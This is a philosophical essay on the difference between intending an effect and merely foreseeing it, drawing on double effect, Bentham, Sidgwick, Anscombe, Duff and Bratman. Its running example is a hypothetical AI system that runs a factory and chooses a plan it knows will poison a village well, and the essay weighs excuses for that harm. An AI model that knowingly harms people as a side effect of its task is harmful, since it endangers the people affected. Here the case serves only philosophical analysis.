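# Does an AI system that foresees every consequence of its plan intend them all?

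## What it means to intend an effect, and what it means only to foresee it

Philosophers use the word "intention" for several things: a plan for the future (someone intends to finish an article by the end of the month), the purpose behind what a person is doing now (typing in order to write the opening sentence), and the fact that a person is doing something intentionally. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), and much of the field tries to explain how the three are related. A narrower problem is which results of an act a person intends, since almost every act has results beyond the one the person wanted. A commuter who drives to work, for example, knows that the drive will also wear down the tyres and slow the cars behind, and the question is whether the commuter intends those effects too.

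Many philosophers hold that an agent intends only the effects it acts to bring about, either as its goal or as a means to that goal. Any other effect the agent expects is a foreseen side effect. Other philosophers hold that a person who acts knowing what will happen intends all of it. The dispute developed around human action, and criminal courts have had to take positions on it. It also matters for AI systems that choose among plans by predicting their effects, since such a system might foresee far more than any person could.

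### Two bombers and a prison wall

The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. *Double Effect*, on the website The Information Philosopher, traces them to Elizabeth Anscombe's discussion of terror bombing in the Second World War and to similar cases of Jonathan Bennett's, from which Michael Bratman built the pair now in common use. In Bratman's version, both pilots want to help their side win and intend to do so by dropping bombs to weaken the enemy. The terror bomber aims to kill civilians because their deaths will break the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber aims at a military target, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby.

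The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* stipulates that the terror bomber and the tactical bomber are equally certain of causing the same number of deaths. Since their predictions and death tolls are the same, the difference between them must be whether their plans depend on the deaths. The terror bomber's raid fails if everyone reaches the shelters, whereas the tactical bomber's does not.

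Many people who compare the two cases conclude that the terror bomber acts wrongly but that the tactical bomber might not. The doctrine of double effect builds on that reaction. It holds that an agent can sometimes be permitted to cause a harm as a side effect, under further conditions, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Foreseeing a death without intending it is not enough to excuse causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Wanting only to relieve the pain would not excuse the doctor.

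The same difference is less clear-cut in a real case. On 13 December 1867, members of the Irish Republican Brotherhood exploded gunpowder against the wall of a prison in Clerkenwell, London, to free two comrades. The Brotherhood, whose members were known as Fenians, was a secret society that sought an independent Irish republic. According to Rachel Barrett's article *Fenian London* (The London Archives, 2026), the blast brought down 60 feet of wall, wrecked the tenements across the road, killed 12 people and injured more than 100. Nobody escaped, because the prison had kept the inmates in their cells that afternoon. A court convicted only one man, Michael Barrett, who denied any part in it and had witnesses who said he was in Scotland at the time. He was hanged in May 1868.

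In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the philosopher R. A. Duff simplifies this case by supposing that Michael Barrett did plant the bomb and was certain that it would kill people living nearby. (The historical bombers may not have been certain of this, since they badly overestimated how much powder the wall required.) Duff argues that even then, Barrett did not intend to kill. He wanted a hole in the wall. His belief that the bomb would cause deaths was not his reason for planting it, and he would have had no cause for disappointment if it had killed nobody.

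### Intending an effect and bringing it about intentionally

Duff thinks that Barrett was fully responsible for the deaths, that he killed those people, and that he did so intentionally. Duff can say this while denying that Barrett intended the deaths, because he distinguishes two notions that ordinary speech tends to treat as one. An agent *intends* an effect if it acts in order to bring that effect about. It *brings an effect about intentionally* if it knowingly causes the effect and must answer for having done so. Everything that an agent successfully does on purpose meets both definitions. On Duff's account, Barrett's killings meet only the second.

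Duff illustrates the condition about having to answer for the effect with a walker who crosses a snow-covered lawn, knowing that this will leave marks in the snow. It would be odd to say that the walker marked the snow intentionally. Duff thinks this is because calling an act intentional means, in part, holding the agent responsible for it, so that one may ask the agent to explain or justify it. If there is no reason to keep the snow smooth, the walker has nothing to explain. Duff rejects the alternative explanation that the statement is true but pointless, in the way that it is true but misleading to announce that a colleague who never drinks is sober today. If there was a good reason to leave the lawn untouched, and the walker knew of it, then the walker marked the snow intentionally, even though the walker's purpose and the footprints are the same as in the first case.

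An agent intentionally brings about the effects it acted for, and also the expected effects that gave it a reason *not* to act. It does not intentionally bring about expected effects that gave it no reason either way. Duff uses the word "despite" for effects that counted against acting, as when he says Barrett intended to explode the bomb "despite the fact that it would cause death". This description includes the deaths in what Barrett did without making them his aim.

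This makes "intentionally" partly a moral verdict, as Duff openly says. Suppose an examiner fails a bad thesis, knowing that the result will end the student's career. A critic may say that the examiner ruined the career intentionally, though perhaps justifiably. The examiner may reply that careers are not an examiner's concern, so there is nothing to justify. The two can agree about everything the examiner was thinking and still disagree, because their dispute is about an examiner's duties. Duff's account also treats good and bad side effects differently. An employer who opens a factory in a poor district only because labour is cheap there, knowing that this will help the unemployed, does not help them intentionally and earns no praise for it. Had the expected side effect been a harm, the employer would have had to answer for it. Whether the agent *intended* an effect depends instead on what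 the agent treated as a reason for acting, and other people's views about its duties do not change that.

### The factory case and the disputed principle

Suppose an AI system runs a factory and can choose among several production plans. For each plan, it predicts what will follow: the goods, the costs, the waste, and where the waste goes. It ranks each predicted outcome as a whole and carries out the plan whose outcome ranks highest. The system predicts with certainty that this plan will poison the well of a nearby village. The poisoning does nothing to help production, since the factory would turn out the same goods at the same cost if the well somehow stayed clean. But the poisoned well was part of the outcome that the system ranked highest, so the system did not overlook it.

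The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention adapts a similar, older case of Anscombe's, in which someone paid to pump water into a house's cistern keeps pumping after realising that the water is poisoned. The entry concludes, as Duff does about Barrett, that the pumper poisons the household intentionally without having intended to. The factory system differs in a way that may matter. The pumper learns of the poison partway through, while the system knew about the well before it started and chose this outcome over others it had examined.

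By Duff's standard the system poisons the well intentionally, because harm to villagers is plainly a reason against a plan. (Duff is writing about people and the criminal law, so this takes for granted that an AI system is the kind of thing that can answer for what it does.) It remains open whether the system *intends* the poisoning. Those who think so rely on a general principle:

*If an agent chooses an act and foresees an effect as certain, it intends that effect.*

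The principle applies even if the agent does not want the effect, welcome it or have any use for it. On Duff's sensible reading, an agent foresees an effect as certain if it fully expects the effect, would be amazed if it failed to occur, and so cannot truly hope to avoid it, even if other results are possible. An effect is merely probable if the agent would bet on it when forced to bet. Some versions of the principle cover probable effects too. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought it best, for exact discussion, to count as intended "all the consequences of an act that are foreseen as certain or probable", because people cannot escape responsibility for them. But being responsible for an effect does not entail intending it. Duff, for example, agrees that Barrett was responsible for deaths he foresaw but denies that Barrett intended them.

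The disagreement is partly about the word "intend". If it means "act in order to bring about", the principle looks obviously false, and if it means "knowingly choose", the principle is trivially true. Duff concedes something to both sides about usage, but he thinks the real disagreement is moral and concerns what we should hold a responsible agent to. Defining the word also doesn't settle whether an agent that foresees a whole outcome and chooses it over the others can have acted for the sake of only part of it.

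### What near-perfect foresight changes

The principle has limited reach for human agents because people foresee so little. A human manager who picked the same production plan might never have thought about groundwater. In that case the principle implies that the manager intended a few unwanted effects, such as the noise and the electricity bill, but not that the manager intended to poison the well. One could accept that result without much discomfort.

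Suppose the agent has near-perfect foresight, meaning that it predicts almost everything each available plan will cause and is almost always right. If the principle is true, the agent intends nearly everything that follows from its acts, including the poisoned well, the worn tyres on the delivery lorries and the muddy patch by the gate. Almost none of these effects are side effects. If the principle is false, better prediction adds to the side effects the agent foresees but not to the effects it intends. Duff's notion gives an answer between these, on which the agent brings about the poisoning intentionally but probably not the mud.

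The rival views disagree about only a modest number of the effects an ordinary person brings about, but about almost all of those a near-perfect predictor brings about, so the predictor is a good test case. It is also a simpler one. Duff leaves unsettled whether someone intentionally causes a harm they thought probable if they would have held back had it been certain. That question seldom arises for an agent that is nearly always sure and nearly always right.

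### Excuses, justifications and the plea that a harm was incidental

Suppose someone blames the system for the well. In *A Plea for Excuses*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) distinguished two replies to an accusation. Someone who offers a *justification* admits the act and argues that it was right, or at least permissible. Someone who offers an *excuse* admits that the act was bad and argues that the agent should not bear the full blame. In Austin's example, a person who dropped a tea-tray could justify it by saying "An emotional storm was about to break out", since dropping the tray was a sensible way to head off the storm, or excuse it by saying "There was a wasp". In the factory case, a defender might try to justify the plan by arguing that the goods were a medicine that saved far more people than the well harmed. A defender who offers an excuse instead grants that the system should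 not have run the plan but asks for a milder judgement.

Marcia Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that justifications and excuses both exculpate, and that writers have found it hard to agree on how they differ. Excuses usually work only in part. Austin remarks that the average excuse gets a person only "out of the fire into the frying pan".

Among his examples of excuses is the claim that the agent was really doing something quite different and that the bad thing "was only incidental". This excuse of incidental harm is the one that matters for the factory, and it runs together three pleas that are better kept apart:

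- "I did not know."
- "I could not avoid it."
- "I was not aiming at it."

Peter Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, lists close everyday relatives of all three, such as "He didn't know", "He couldn't help it" and "He didn't mean to". He points out that someone who makes such a plea still accepts that the agent is a responsible one, and denies only that this particular injury came from ill will or contempt. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of malice, but I will not resent it in the same way. Someone who says "He's only a child" is making a different kind of defence, that we should not treat the person as someone to resent at all. A defender of the factory system who said that it was only a machine would be making this second kind of defence, and would not need to argue that the harm was incidental.

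The pleas can succeed or fail separately. The real Clerkenwell bombers, if they misjudged the powder, might have said that they did not know. The tactical bomber cannot say that, but he can say that he was not aiming at the civilians, and if there was no other way to hit the target, he can add that he could not avoid killing them. The factory system knew about the well. Whether it could have avoided the poisoning depends on what other plans it had and what it would have had to give up to follow them. "I could not avoid it" is also the plea that most easily becomes a justification. Strawson's examples of it include "It was the only way", and he describes an agent who reluctantly causes an injury for reasons that acceptably override the reluctance, an agent who is close to saying that it did the right thing.

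The factory case therefore raises two separate questions: whether foresight makes an effect intended, and whether foresight takes away the excuse. Duff's treatment of Barrett shows how a person can answer no to the first and still hold the agent fully responsible. Someone can also think that an agent intended an effect and still excuse him. During the Second World War a man named Steane, trapped in Germany with his family, made radio broadcasts for the Germans under threats to himself and his family. An English appeal court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not proved that he intended to assist the enemy. Duff reports that critics of the court thought Steane did intend to assist the enemy, as his way of keeping his family out of a concentration camp, but that the court should still have acquitted him because he acted under duress.

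## The view that whoever chooses with foresight intends every foreseen result

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, gave one of the earliest careful statements of this view in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He divided intended consequences into two kinds. A consequence is *directly* intentional if the prospect of producing it helped cause the agent to act. It is *obliquely* intentional if the agent foresaw it as likely but the prospect of it did not help cause the act.

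Bentham illustrates this with different versions of what Sir Walter Tyrrel was thinking when he shot King William II of England during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred or to rob the body, the death was directly intentional, as an end in the first case and as a means in the second. If Tyrrel never thought of the king's death, it was unintentional. In another version, Tyrrel aims at the stag and does not want to kill the king, but he shoots even though he sees that he is as likely to hit one as the other. Bentham says that Tyrrel then killed the king intentionally, though only obliquely. Tyrrel was far from certain in this version, so Bentham's view covers more than the effects an agent is sure of.

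Bentham's direct intention corresponds to what other philosophers call intention, and his oblique intention to what they call foresight of a side effect. Someone who thinks we intend only what we act to bring about could accept every distinction Bentham draws and object only to his calling foreseen side effects "intentional". Duff suggests that Bentham grouped the two kinds of intention together because he saw no crucial moral difference between them.

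In the next chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham holds that an agent must intend a consequence, directly or obliquely, if the agent acts intentionally, knows all the circumstances, understands how they bear on that consequence, and does not wrongly believe that something will prevent it. If Tyrrel knew that the king was riding into the path of the arrow, then even if he did not wish for the king's death, "in a certain sense he intended it".

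Every way Bentham lists for these conditions to fail is a form of ignorance or error. Tyrrel doesn't see the king behind some bushes, or doesn't know that somebody has poisoned the arrow, or thinks he sees a bank of earth that would stop it. An agent with near-perfect foresight would hardly ever make such mistakes. So on Bentham's view, the factory system obliquely intends to poison the well, and it intends nearly everything else its plan will cause.

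Sidgwick used the word "intention" as broadly as Bentham did, but without Bentham's two labels. He admits in *Methods of Ethics* that people usually take the intention of an act to be the results the agent desired, but he keeps the wider sense and uses "motive" for what the agent wanted. He can therefore say that a man who commits perjury to save his parent's life has a good motive and a wrong intention. The example gives the wider usage little support, because lying to the court is the man's means of saving his parent, so he intends it on the narrower view too.

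Sidgwick has a better reason, which goes beyond his point about responsibility. He writes that undesired results that accompany the desired ones are "clearly chosen or willed by us". This is a claim about choice itself, that a person who chooses an act knowing what will come with it chooses those results too. The most developed argument for the view, made a century later, starts from the same thought.

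### Who started it

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, calls Sidgwick's definition of intention "obviously incorrect" and also the most important thing about him. She notes that John Stuart Mill assumed nobody needs to calculate the consequences of a particular murder or theft, while English moral philosophers from Sidgwick onwards judged every act by its expected results. She names the later outlook "consequentialism" and attributes the change to Sidgwick's refusal to distinguish intended from foreseen results in judging responsibility.

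The chronology undermines Anscombe's historical explanation. Bentham published his chapters before Mill was born, and the jurist John Austin (not the J. L. Austin who wrote on excuses) also treated foresight as proof of intention in his 1828 lectures on jurisprudence. Since utilitarians already held this idea before Mill wrote, it can hardly explain by itself how philosophers after Mill came to differ from him. Cremaschi, in *Anscombe on Consequentialism and Absolute Prohibitions*, argues more generally that Anscombe misunderstood the history of utilitarianism. These points don't affect her objection that the definition is wrong, which would be just as strong or weak against Bentham.

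### Chisholm's principle

In 1970 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed a more exact principle, which he called the diffusiveness of intention. Duff quotes it and gives Chisholm's example, in which a hunter fires at a stag to kill it, knowing that in killing it he will also kill the king. Let *p* be the death of the stag and *q* the death of the king. The hunter acts with the intention of bringing about *p*, and he believes that by bringing about *p* he will bring about *p and q*. If he is rational, the principle implies that he acts with the intention of bringing about *p and q*.

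The principle stops there. It does not allow the further step from intending *p and q* to intending *q*, and Chisholm denies that the hunter acts with the intention of bringing about the king's death. He says only that the death is "at least a part of what I intend". Boyle and Sullivan (1977), in *The diffusiveness of intention principle*, point out how far this is from Sidgwick, for whom the hunter intends the king's death, full stop. (They reject even Chisholm's weaker principle.)

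Applied to the factory, Chisholm's principle implies that the system intends the combined result of producing goods and poisoning the well, but not that it intends to poison the well. That further conclusion requires the premise that whoever intends a whole intends each of its parts. Chisholm does not supply this premise, and his verdict on the hunter suggests that he would reject it. He also considers describing such effects as ones the agent consents to without intending.

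### The package argument

The package argument reaches the stronger conclusion by asking what an agent decides. Its main expositors all want to avoid that conclusion. Michael Bratman set out a version in 1987, and Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, and Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, treat it as a puzzle that a theory of intention has to solve. The argument goes as follows:

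1. If a clear-headed agent seriously considers an effect of an act and chooses the act anyway, it decides on the whole scenario, including that effect.
2. A rational agent intends whatever it decides on.
3. So if a clear-headed and rational agent seriously considers an effect of an act and chooses the act anyway, it intends that effect.

The words "including that effect" are important in premise 1. If the agent decided only on the scenario as a whole, the argument would get no further than Chisholm did. Peet rules this out by holding that an agent who decides to do one thing, having seriously considered that it will result in another, thereby decides to do the other as well.

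Bratman defends premise 1 as a matter of intellectual honesty. Once I have seriously considered an effect, I can see that the question is whether to accept the act and the effect together. If I then claim to have decided only on the act, I am answering an easier question than the one I faced. Bratman compares this to "bad faith", Jean-Paul Sartre's term for deceiving oneself about one's own choices.

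An agent who considers effects one at a time may also go ahead with a plan that does more harm than good. Suppose that a plan brings a benefit worth 10 and three separate harms, each as bad as a loss of 4. The benefit is larger than any one of the harms, but together they come to 12. Bratman calls the strategy of noticing drawbacks and then setting them aside "Divide and Ignore", and an agent who decides between whole scenarios avoids it.

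Rozeboom accepts premise 1 but doesn't think this second consideration establishes it. An agent could add up all the drawbacks correctly, form a true belief about the total, and still decide only on the act. He defends the premise differently, with the example of a father who realises he can't both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. The father decides to go to the interview. But because the choice makes him uncomfortable, he never decides to leave his child at school, and instead treats that as something he predicts will happen.

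Rozeboom thinks that the father has failed to make up his mind. While we deliberate, we hold back from each option because we are not yet willing to accept its drawbacks, and a decision settles the matter by making us willing. Merely believing that the drawbacks exist does not make us willing. If the father decides and then learns of a serious drawback he had missed, the discovery may well make him reconsider, which it could not do if believing in the drawback were enough to reconcile him to it. Rozeboom concludes that a decision that really settles what to do must be, in part, a decision to accept the drawbacks.

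This is a good argument that a settled agent must do more than predict, but I find it less clear about what else the agent must do.

Rozeboom borrows the phrase "deliberate toleration" from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, but a person might tolerate a cost without having decided to bring it about. The argument is also mainly about costs. Rozeboom extends it to the good features of an act, arguing that a rational agent's decision includes whatever the agent sees as a reason for acting, but the argument does not cover effects to which the agent is indifferent.

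The case for premise 2 is simpler. Many philosophers, including Donald Davidson, Harry Frankfurt and John Searle, hold that deciding to do something just is forming an intention to do it. Peet adds that when we think about what to do and settle on an answer, we seem to form an intention, just as we form a belief when we think about what is true and settle on an answer.

He also tests the premise on Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone offers a person a fortune for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not the person goes on to drink it. The offer seems to give the person a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. But even here, a reason to intend to drink it is also a reason to decide to drink it, and vice versa. If somebody asked us to decide to drink the toxin without intending to, it would be hard to know what they were asking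 for.

If we give up premise 2 and say that agents do not always intend what they decide on, we also need another account of how their intentions are connected with their decisions. Gilbert Harman, who keeps premise 2 and rejects premise 1, thought it extremely difficult to see what that connection could be.

### Ben and the gas

Peet develops the argument through a case he adapts from Anscombe's poisoned cistern. A billionaire offers Ben money to pump poisonous gas into a house, and will pay him if and only if the house fills with gas. Ben accepts and starts pumping. He then discovers that a family is inside and will die if he carries on. He does not want to kill anyone, but he will lose the money if he stops. He begrudgingly keeps pumping, and the family dies.

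Ben knew that the family would die and thought seriously about it before he went ahead. By premise 1, he decided to kill them, since their deaths were part of the scenario he chose. By premise 2, if he was rational, he intended what he decided on. So Ben intended to kill the family, even though their deaths earned him nothing.

A shorter argument leads to the same conclusion. Most people would agree that Ben killed the family intentionally. According to what philosophers call the simple view, anyone who does something intentionally intends to do it, so Ben intended to kill them. The simple view has some appeal, because what we do intentionally seems to be what we choose to do, and choosing seems to involve forming an intention. Duff's distinction between intending an effect and bringing it about intentionally blocks this argument but not the package argument, where the word "intentionally"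 never appears.

Hardly anybody thinks Ben intended to kill the family, which counts against both routes. Peet reports that philosophers generally treat such effects as unintended, and that Joshua Knobe found something similar among people with no philosophical training. In comparable cases, they readily said that an agent had brought about a foreseen effect intentionally, but most avoided saying that the agent had intended it. If those judgements are right, the package argument has a false premise or needs a more careful reading.

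### Predicting an effect and considering it

The argument covers only effects that the agent seriously considers. Ben considers the deaths, but he probably gives no thought to what the gas will do to the wallpaper. The argument therefore does not imply that he intends to damage it.

The factory system, by contrast, predicts almost every effect of every available plan before choosing one. If predicting an effect counts as considering it, then by premise 1 the system decides on almost every effect of its plan, and by premise 2 it intends those effects.

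But predicting an effect may not be enough to intend it. Rozeboom notes that Harman's statement of premise 1 also required rational agents to consider every potentially significant side effect of every option when deliberating. Rozeboom and Bratman both reject that requirement as too strong. Their own versions of the premise concern what an agent decides once it has considered an effect, and leave open how many known effects it must consider.

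Suppose the factory system has one component that forecasts each plan's effects and another that scores the forecasts. The scoring formula might subtract points for a poisoned well, and the plan might still score highest because the goods are worth so much. This system resembles a person who weighs a harm and goes ahead, so premise 1 seems to apply. If the formula instead has no term for the well, the forecast still includes the poisoning, but the plan would get the same score if the well stayed clean. It is doubtful that this system has *considered* the poisoning in the sense the argument needs. Rozeboom's defence of premise 1 starts from drawbacks that hold an agent back until it accepts them, and the poisoning never held this system back.

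Awkwardly, the package argument may not apply to a system that gives the villagers no weight, though it implies that a system that gives them some weight and poisons them anyway intends to do so. We could say that a person who foresees a death and refuses to think about it is being dishonest with himself, but this is harder to say of a system whose designers left the well out of the formula. Sidgwick's definition avoids the difficulty because it depends only on what the agent foresaw, so it counts both systems as intending to poison the well.

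## The view that an agent intends only what it acts for

On Sidgwick's definition, what an agent intends depends on what it foresaw. On the rival view, it depends on the agent's reasons for acting.

Anscombe gave the rival view its best-known modern form in *Intention* (1957). At the time, she was campaigning against Oxford University's decision to award an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the US president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The philosopher Rachael Wiseman argues that the book came out of this and similar disputes. Anscombe charged that Truman had killed innocent people as a means of making Japan surrender. To defend this charge, she needed an account of what someone chooses as a means, and that account could not excuse Truman merely because he would have preferred to win without killing anybody.

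### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe proposes that people act intentionally when the question "Why?", in the sense that asks for a reason for acting, applies to what they are doing. In her example, a man at a pump is asked why he is moving his arm up and down, and he may answer that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the cistern of a house, and he is filling the cistern to poison the people inside. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing. His arm also casts a shadow on some rocks, and the pump clicks. He may be well aware of both, but he mentions neither in his answers.

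The paid pumper who keeps going after learning of the poison comes from the same discussion. If pumping is his ordinary job, then by her criteria he does not poison the household intentionally, and she thinks this is the right result. (She uses "intentionally" more narrowly than Duff does.) She reaches a different verdict about a man the poisoner hires specifically for this task. He too may care only about the money, but he is being paid to pump poisoned water, so the poison is part of his reason for pumping.

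The factory system is more like the man doing his ordinary job. It runs the process to make the goods, and it puts the waste into the ground because that is the cheapest way to get rid of it. Poisoning the well is not one of its reasons for doing either, and would not become one if the system grew more certain that it would happen. Someone else may have to work out the system's reasons for it, but that only affects how we find out what the system intends.

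In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe complains that Sidgwick dropped the distinction between intended and foreseen results in judging responsibility "on behalf of everybody and just on its own account" (quoted in *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*). Her example is a man with a child to support. It would be wrong for him to stop supporting the child because he was tired of paying. Now suppose that he must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, where he cannot support the child. If foreseeing the loss of support is as bad as intending it, he has to weigh abandoning the child against the disgraceful act, and may well conclude that he should do the disgraceful act.

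Sidgwick could accept that conclusion, so the example will mostly persuade people who already think that some acts are ruled out whatever follows from refusing them. Anscombe also objects that Sidgwick's doctrine is too lenient, because it lets someone who does a disgraceful thing escape blame for the results by showing that he did not foresee them. In her view, people are responsible for all the bad results of their bad acts and for none of the bad results of their good ones. An agent with near-perfect foresight could seldom use that excuse. Duff's verdict on Barrett shows that one can accept Anscombe's account of intention without her principle about responsibility.

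### The failure test

On Duff's account, an agent acts with the intention of bringing about a result if it wants the result, believes that its act might produce it, and acts because of that want and belief. He also offers a quicker check, which he calls the failure test. The agent intended an expected effect if the act would have been at least partly a failure had the effect not occurred.

The test gives a clear answer in a case on which Duff and Lord Bridge disagree. Lord Bridge was one of the judges who decided *Moloney*, a 1985 murder appeal in the House of Lords. A man desperate to get out of London boards the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester, a city he dislikes. Lord Bridge thought the man clearly intended to go to Manchester, because he was certain to end up there. Duff replies that he did not intend to go there, because his escape would have succeeded just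 as well if the plane had landed at Luton instead. But if he chose the flight because Manchester was his best escape route, then he did intend to go there, even though he disliked the place and was no more certain of his destination than in the first version.

An agent can also want an effect without intending it. In another of Duff's examples, a teacher gives a student's essay the failing grade it deserves, expecting the grade to hurt her and rather hoping it will. If she shrugs it off, the grading has not failed, because the essay still has the right grade. Her hurt is a side effect that the teacher welcomes but did not act to bring about.

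A critic might object that the test can fail to count an agent's means as intended. Suppose a swindler writes to Pat pretending to be a poor widow, and Pat sees through the letter but sends money anyway. The swindler has the money, so his act seems not to have failed, yet he obviously intended to deceive her. Duff answers that we must apply the test using the agent's beliefs when it acts. The swindler thought Pat would send money only if she believed him, so by his own beliefs the letter would fail if it didn't deceive her.

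Now suppose that an unmapped layer of clay keeps the factory's waste away from the well. The system was certain that the waste would reach the well, so one of its predictions was wrong. But no part of its plan has failed, because the plan did not depend on that prediction. By the failure test, the system did not intend to poison the well.

The test requires us to keep the rest of the plan fixed when we imagine that the effect doesn't happen. If we imagine that the well stays clean because the factory has burned down, the plan fails, but the clean well didn't cause the failure.

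### Bratman's three marks

Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, treats intentions as parts of the plans people make to coordinate what they do over time. His example is a runner who intends to reach the track by nine o'clock and knows that the race will wear down her shoes.

Because the runner intends to be at the track, she has to work out how to get there. Her intention also rules out other plans, such as meeting a friend across town at nine, and guides her on the way, because she chooses her route based on where she believes the track is. Her expectation that her shoes will wear down does none of these things. She does not look for ways to wear them down or check during the race that the soles are getting thinner. If the shoes were a family heirloom, Bratman would say that she wore them down intentionally, but still not that she intended to. He cautions that a runner might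 monitor the wear for some other reason, such as estimating how far she has run, so keeping track of an effect does not prove that she intends it.

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman applies these marks to the two bombers. The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the children in the school. If he then thinks of a troop movement that would help the war effort but prompt the enemy to evacuate the children, he has to reject it as incompatible with his plan, whereas the strategic bomber can adopt it. If the children move, the terror bomber has to follow them. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, complains that the usual telling of the story doesn't settle the psychology of either bomber, and Bratman's marks indicate what we would have to add.

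The factory system shows none of the marks of intending to contaminate the well. It does not search for ways to do so. If someone offered a free filter that left production unchanged, the prospect of clean water would give the system no reason to refuse it. And if the waste failed to reach the well, the system would not send more.

To tell whether an agent intends an effect, we have to consider what it would do if the effect came into doubt. Its visible behavior isn't enough. If a system with near-perfect foresight is certain that its plan will poison the well, it has nothing further to work out or correct, so it would behave the same way whether or not it intended the poisoning. Similarly, a terror bomber who is certain of his aim never needs to adjust it, but he would if the children he is targeting moved.

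Bratman also answers the short argument about Ben and the gas by rejecting its premise that whoever does something intentionally intends to do it. He imagines a person playing two video games at once and trying to hit a target in each. There is a reward for hitting either target, but the player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. He hits the first target through considerable skill, so he surely hits it intentionally. But if he therefore intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying equally hard for both. It would be irrational to have two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, yet there is nothing irrational about trying for both targets. So he hit the first target intentionally without intending to hit it, and perhaps Ben also did something intentionally without intending it.

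### The closeness problem

We can easily imagine the factory plan going ahead while the well stays clean, but a harm is much harder to imagine away when it is bound up with the means. Such cases give rise to the closeness problem. Jonathan Bennett raised it with a terror bomber who says he needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would still have worked if they then got up and walked home. By the failure test, he seems not to intend to kill anyone.

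FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, first replies that the bomber has left out a step. He plans to make people seem dead by killing them. Likewise, a man who fires a shotgun at a fleeing mugger's back cannot say he only meant to stop him. FitzPatrick quotes Anscombe's remark that the facts about the means someone chooses "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". The point is much like Duff's about the begging letter, since the bomber knows he has no other way of making people look dead.

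The bomber can still say, however, that his means is to strike people's bodies hard enough to make them look dead, and that their deaths are a further result. A well-known case of Philippa Foot's has the same structure. A large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping his companions as the water rises, and they blow him up with dynamite. They need his body out of the way, but they do not need him to be dead. *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney 2006) discusses a case of Mark Johnston's in which the attackers do not even need anyone to look dead. An enemy commander in a bunker will surrender if his screens show nuclear explosions over his cities, so the attackers need only the explosions.

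Some philosophers accept narrow descriptions like these. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes followers of Aquinas who would allow that a person whose only defence is a flame-thrower can fire it at an attacker at close range and intend only to incapacitate him. Most writers think the reasoning that leads to this conclusion contains a mistake, but they disagree about what it is.

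The problem is worse for an agent that predicts in fine detail, whether we describe its means narrowly or broadly. People think of their means in rough terms, such as "hit the town", but a near-perfect predictor can separate the useful feature of an event from everything that comes with it. The bomber needs observers to see motionless bodies, and the trapped explorers need a certain mass out of a certain hole. If the agent intends only those features, it intends almost no harm, because the harmfulness of a thing is seldom what makes it useful. If we instead count as intended whatever the agent knows to be bound up with its means, it intends almost every harm it causes, because it knows nearly everything that is bound up with them. This returns us to Sidgwick's view.

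We can change the factory case so that the poisoning is much closer to the means. Suppose a mineral in the groundwater clogs the factory's pipes, and the system plans to dissolve it by pumping a toxic solvent into the ground. The same groundwater feeds the village well. The plan requires that the water contain solvent, but not that it be undrinkable. It is no longer obvious whether the system acts in order to poison the well.

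### Harms that make up the means

FitzPatrick's main proposal is that a harm is too close to the means when the means constitutes the harm rather than merely causing it. Turning a runaway trolley onto a side track causes the death of a person further along, but the turning and the death are separate states of affairs. By contrast, a man's being blown to pieces constitutes his being killed in that way, so someone who knows this cannot aim at the first without aiming at the second.

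On this view, whether an agent intends an effect does not depend on how certain the agent is that it will happen. Someone who turns the trolley may be sure that the man on the side track will die and still not intend his death. FitzPatrick does think that some bombers with military targets intend to kill civilians, but not because they are certain the civilians will die. If a bomber kills one militant by obliterating the whole district around him, killing the people who live there is part of destroying the district, which is his means. A bomber who aims only at a munitions plant may be just as certain of killing its neighbours, but he does not use their deaths to destroy the plant.

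In the original factory case, the waste causes the poisoning by seeping through the ground, so the poisoning is unintended on FitzPatrick's account. In the solvent version, having that much toxic solvent in the water constitutes the poisoning, so the system intends to poison the well. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but the villagers' illness is still only an effect of the poisoned water. The system would therefore not intend to make anyone ill, even though the illness is what makes poisoning wells wrong.

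FitzPatrick himself raises a different difficulty. If a university rule makes any student with a failing grade ineligible for financial aid, then having the grade constitutes being ineligible. But a teacher who dislikes the rule can surely give a deserved fail without intending to deprive the student of aid. FitzPatrick therefore limits his proposal to natural connections, excluding those that exist because of other people's rules.

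Timing raises a more serious problem for a near-perfect predictor. FitzPatrick says the explosion constitutes the man's death partly because the two happen at the same moment, or very nearly. He treats it as a harder case when someone cuts an attacker with a knife to escape and the attacker dies a day later. But a sufficiently detailed forecast would also show a gap between the man's body coming apart and his death, with the first causing the second. If whether one event constitutes another depends on how finely the agent divides events, a better predictor could again describe its means without the harm.

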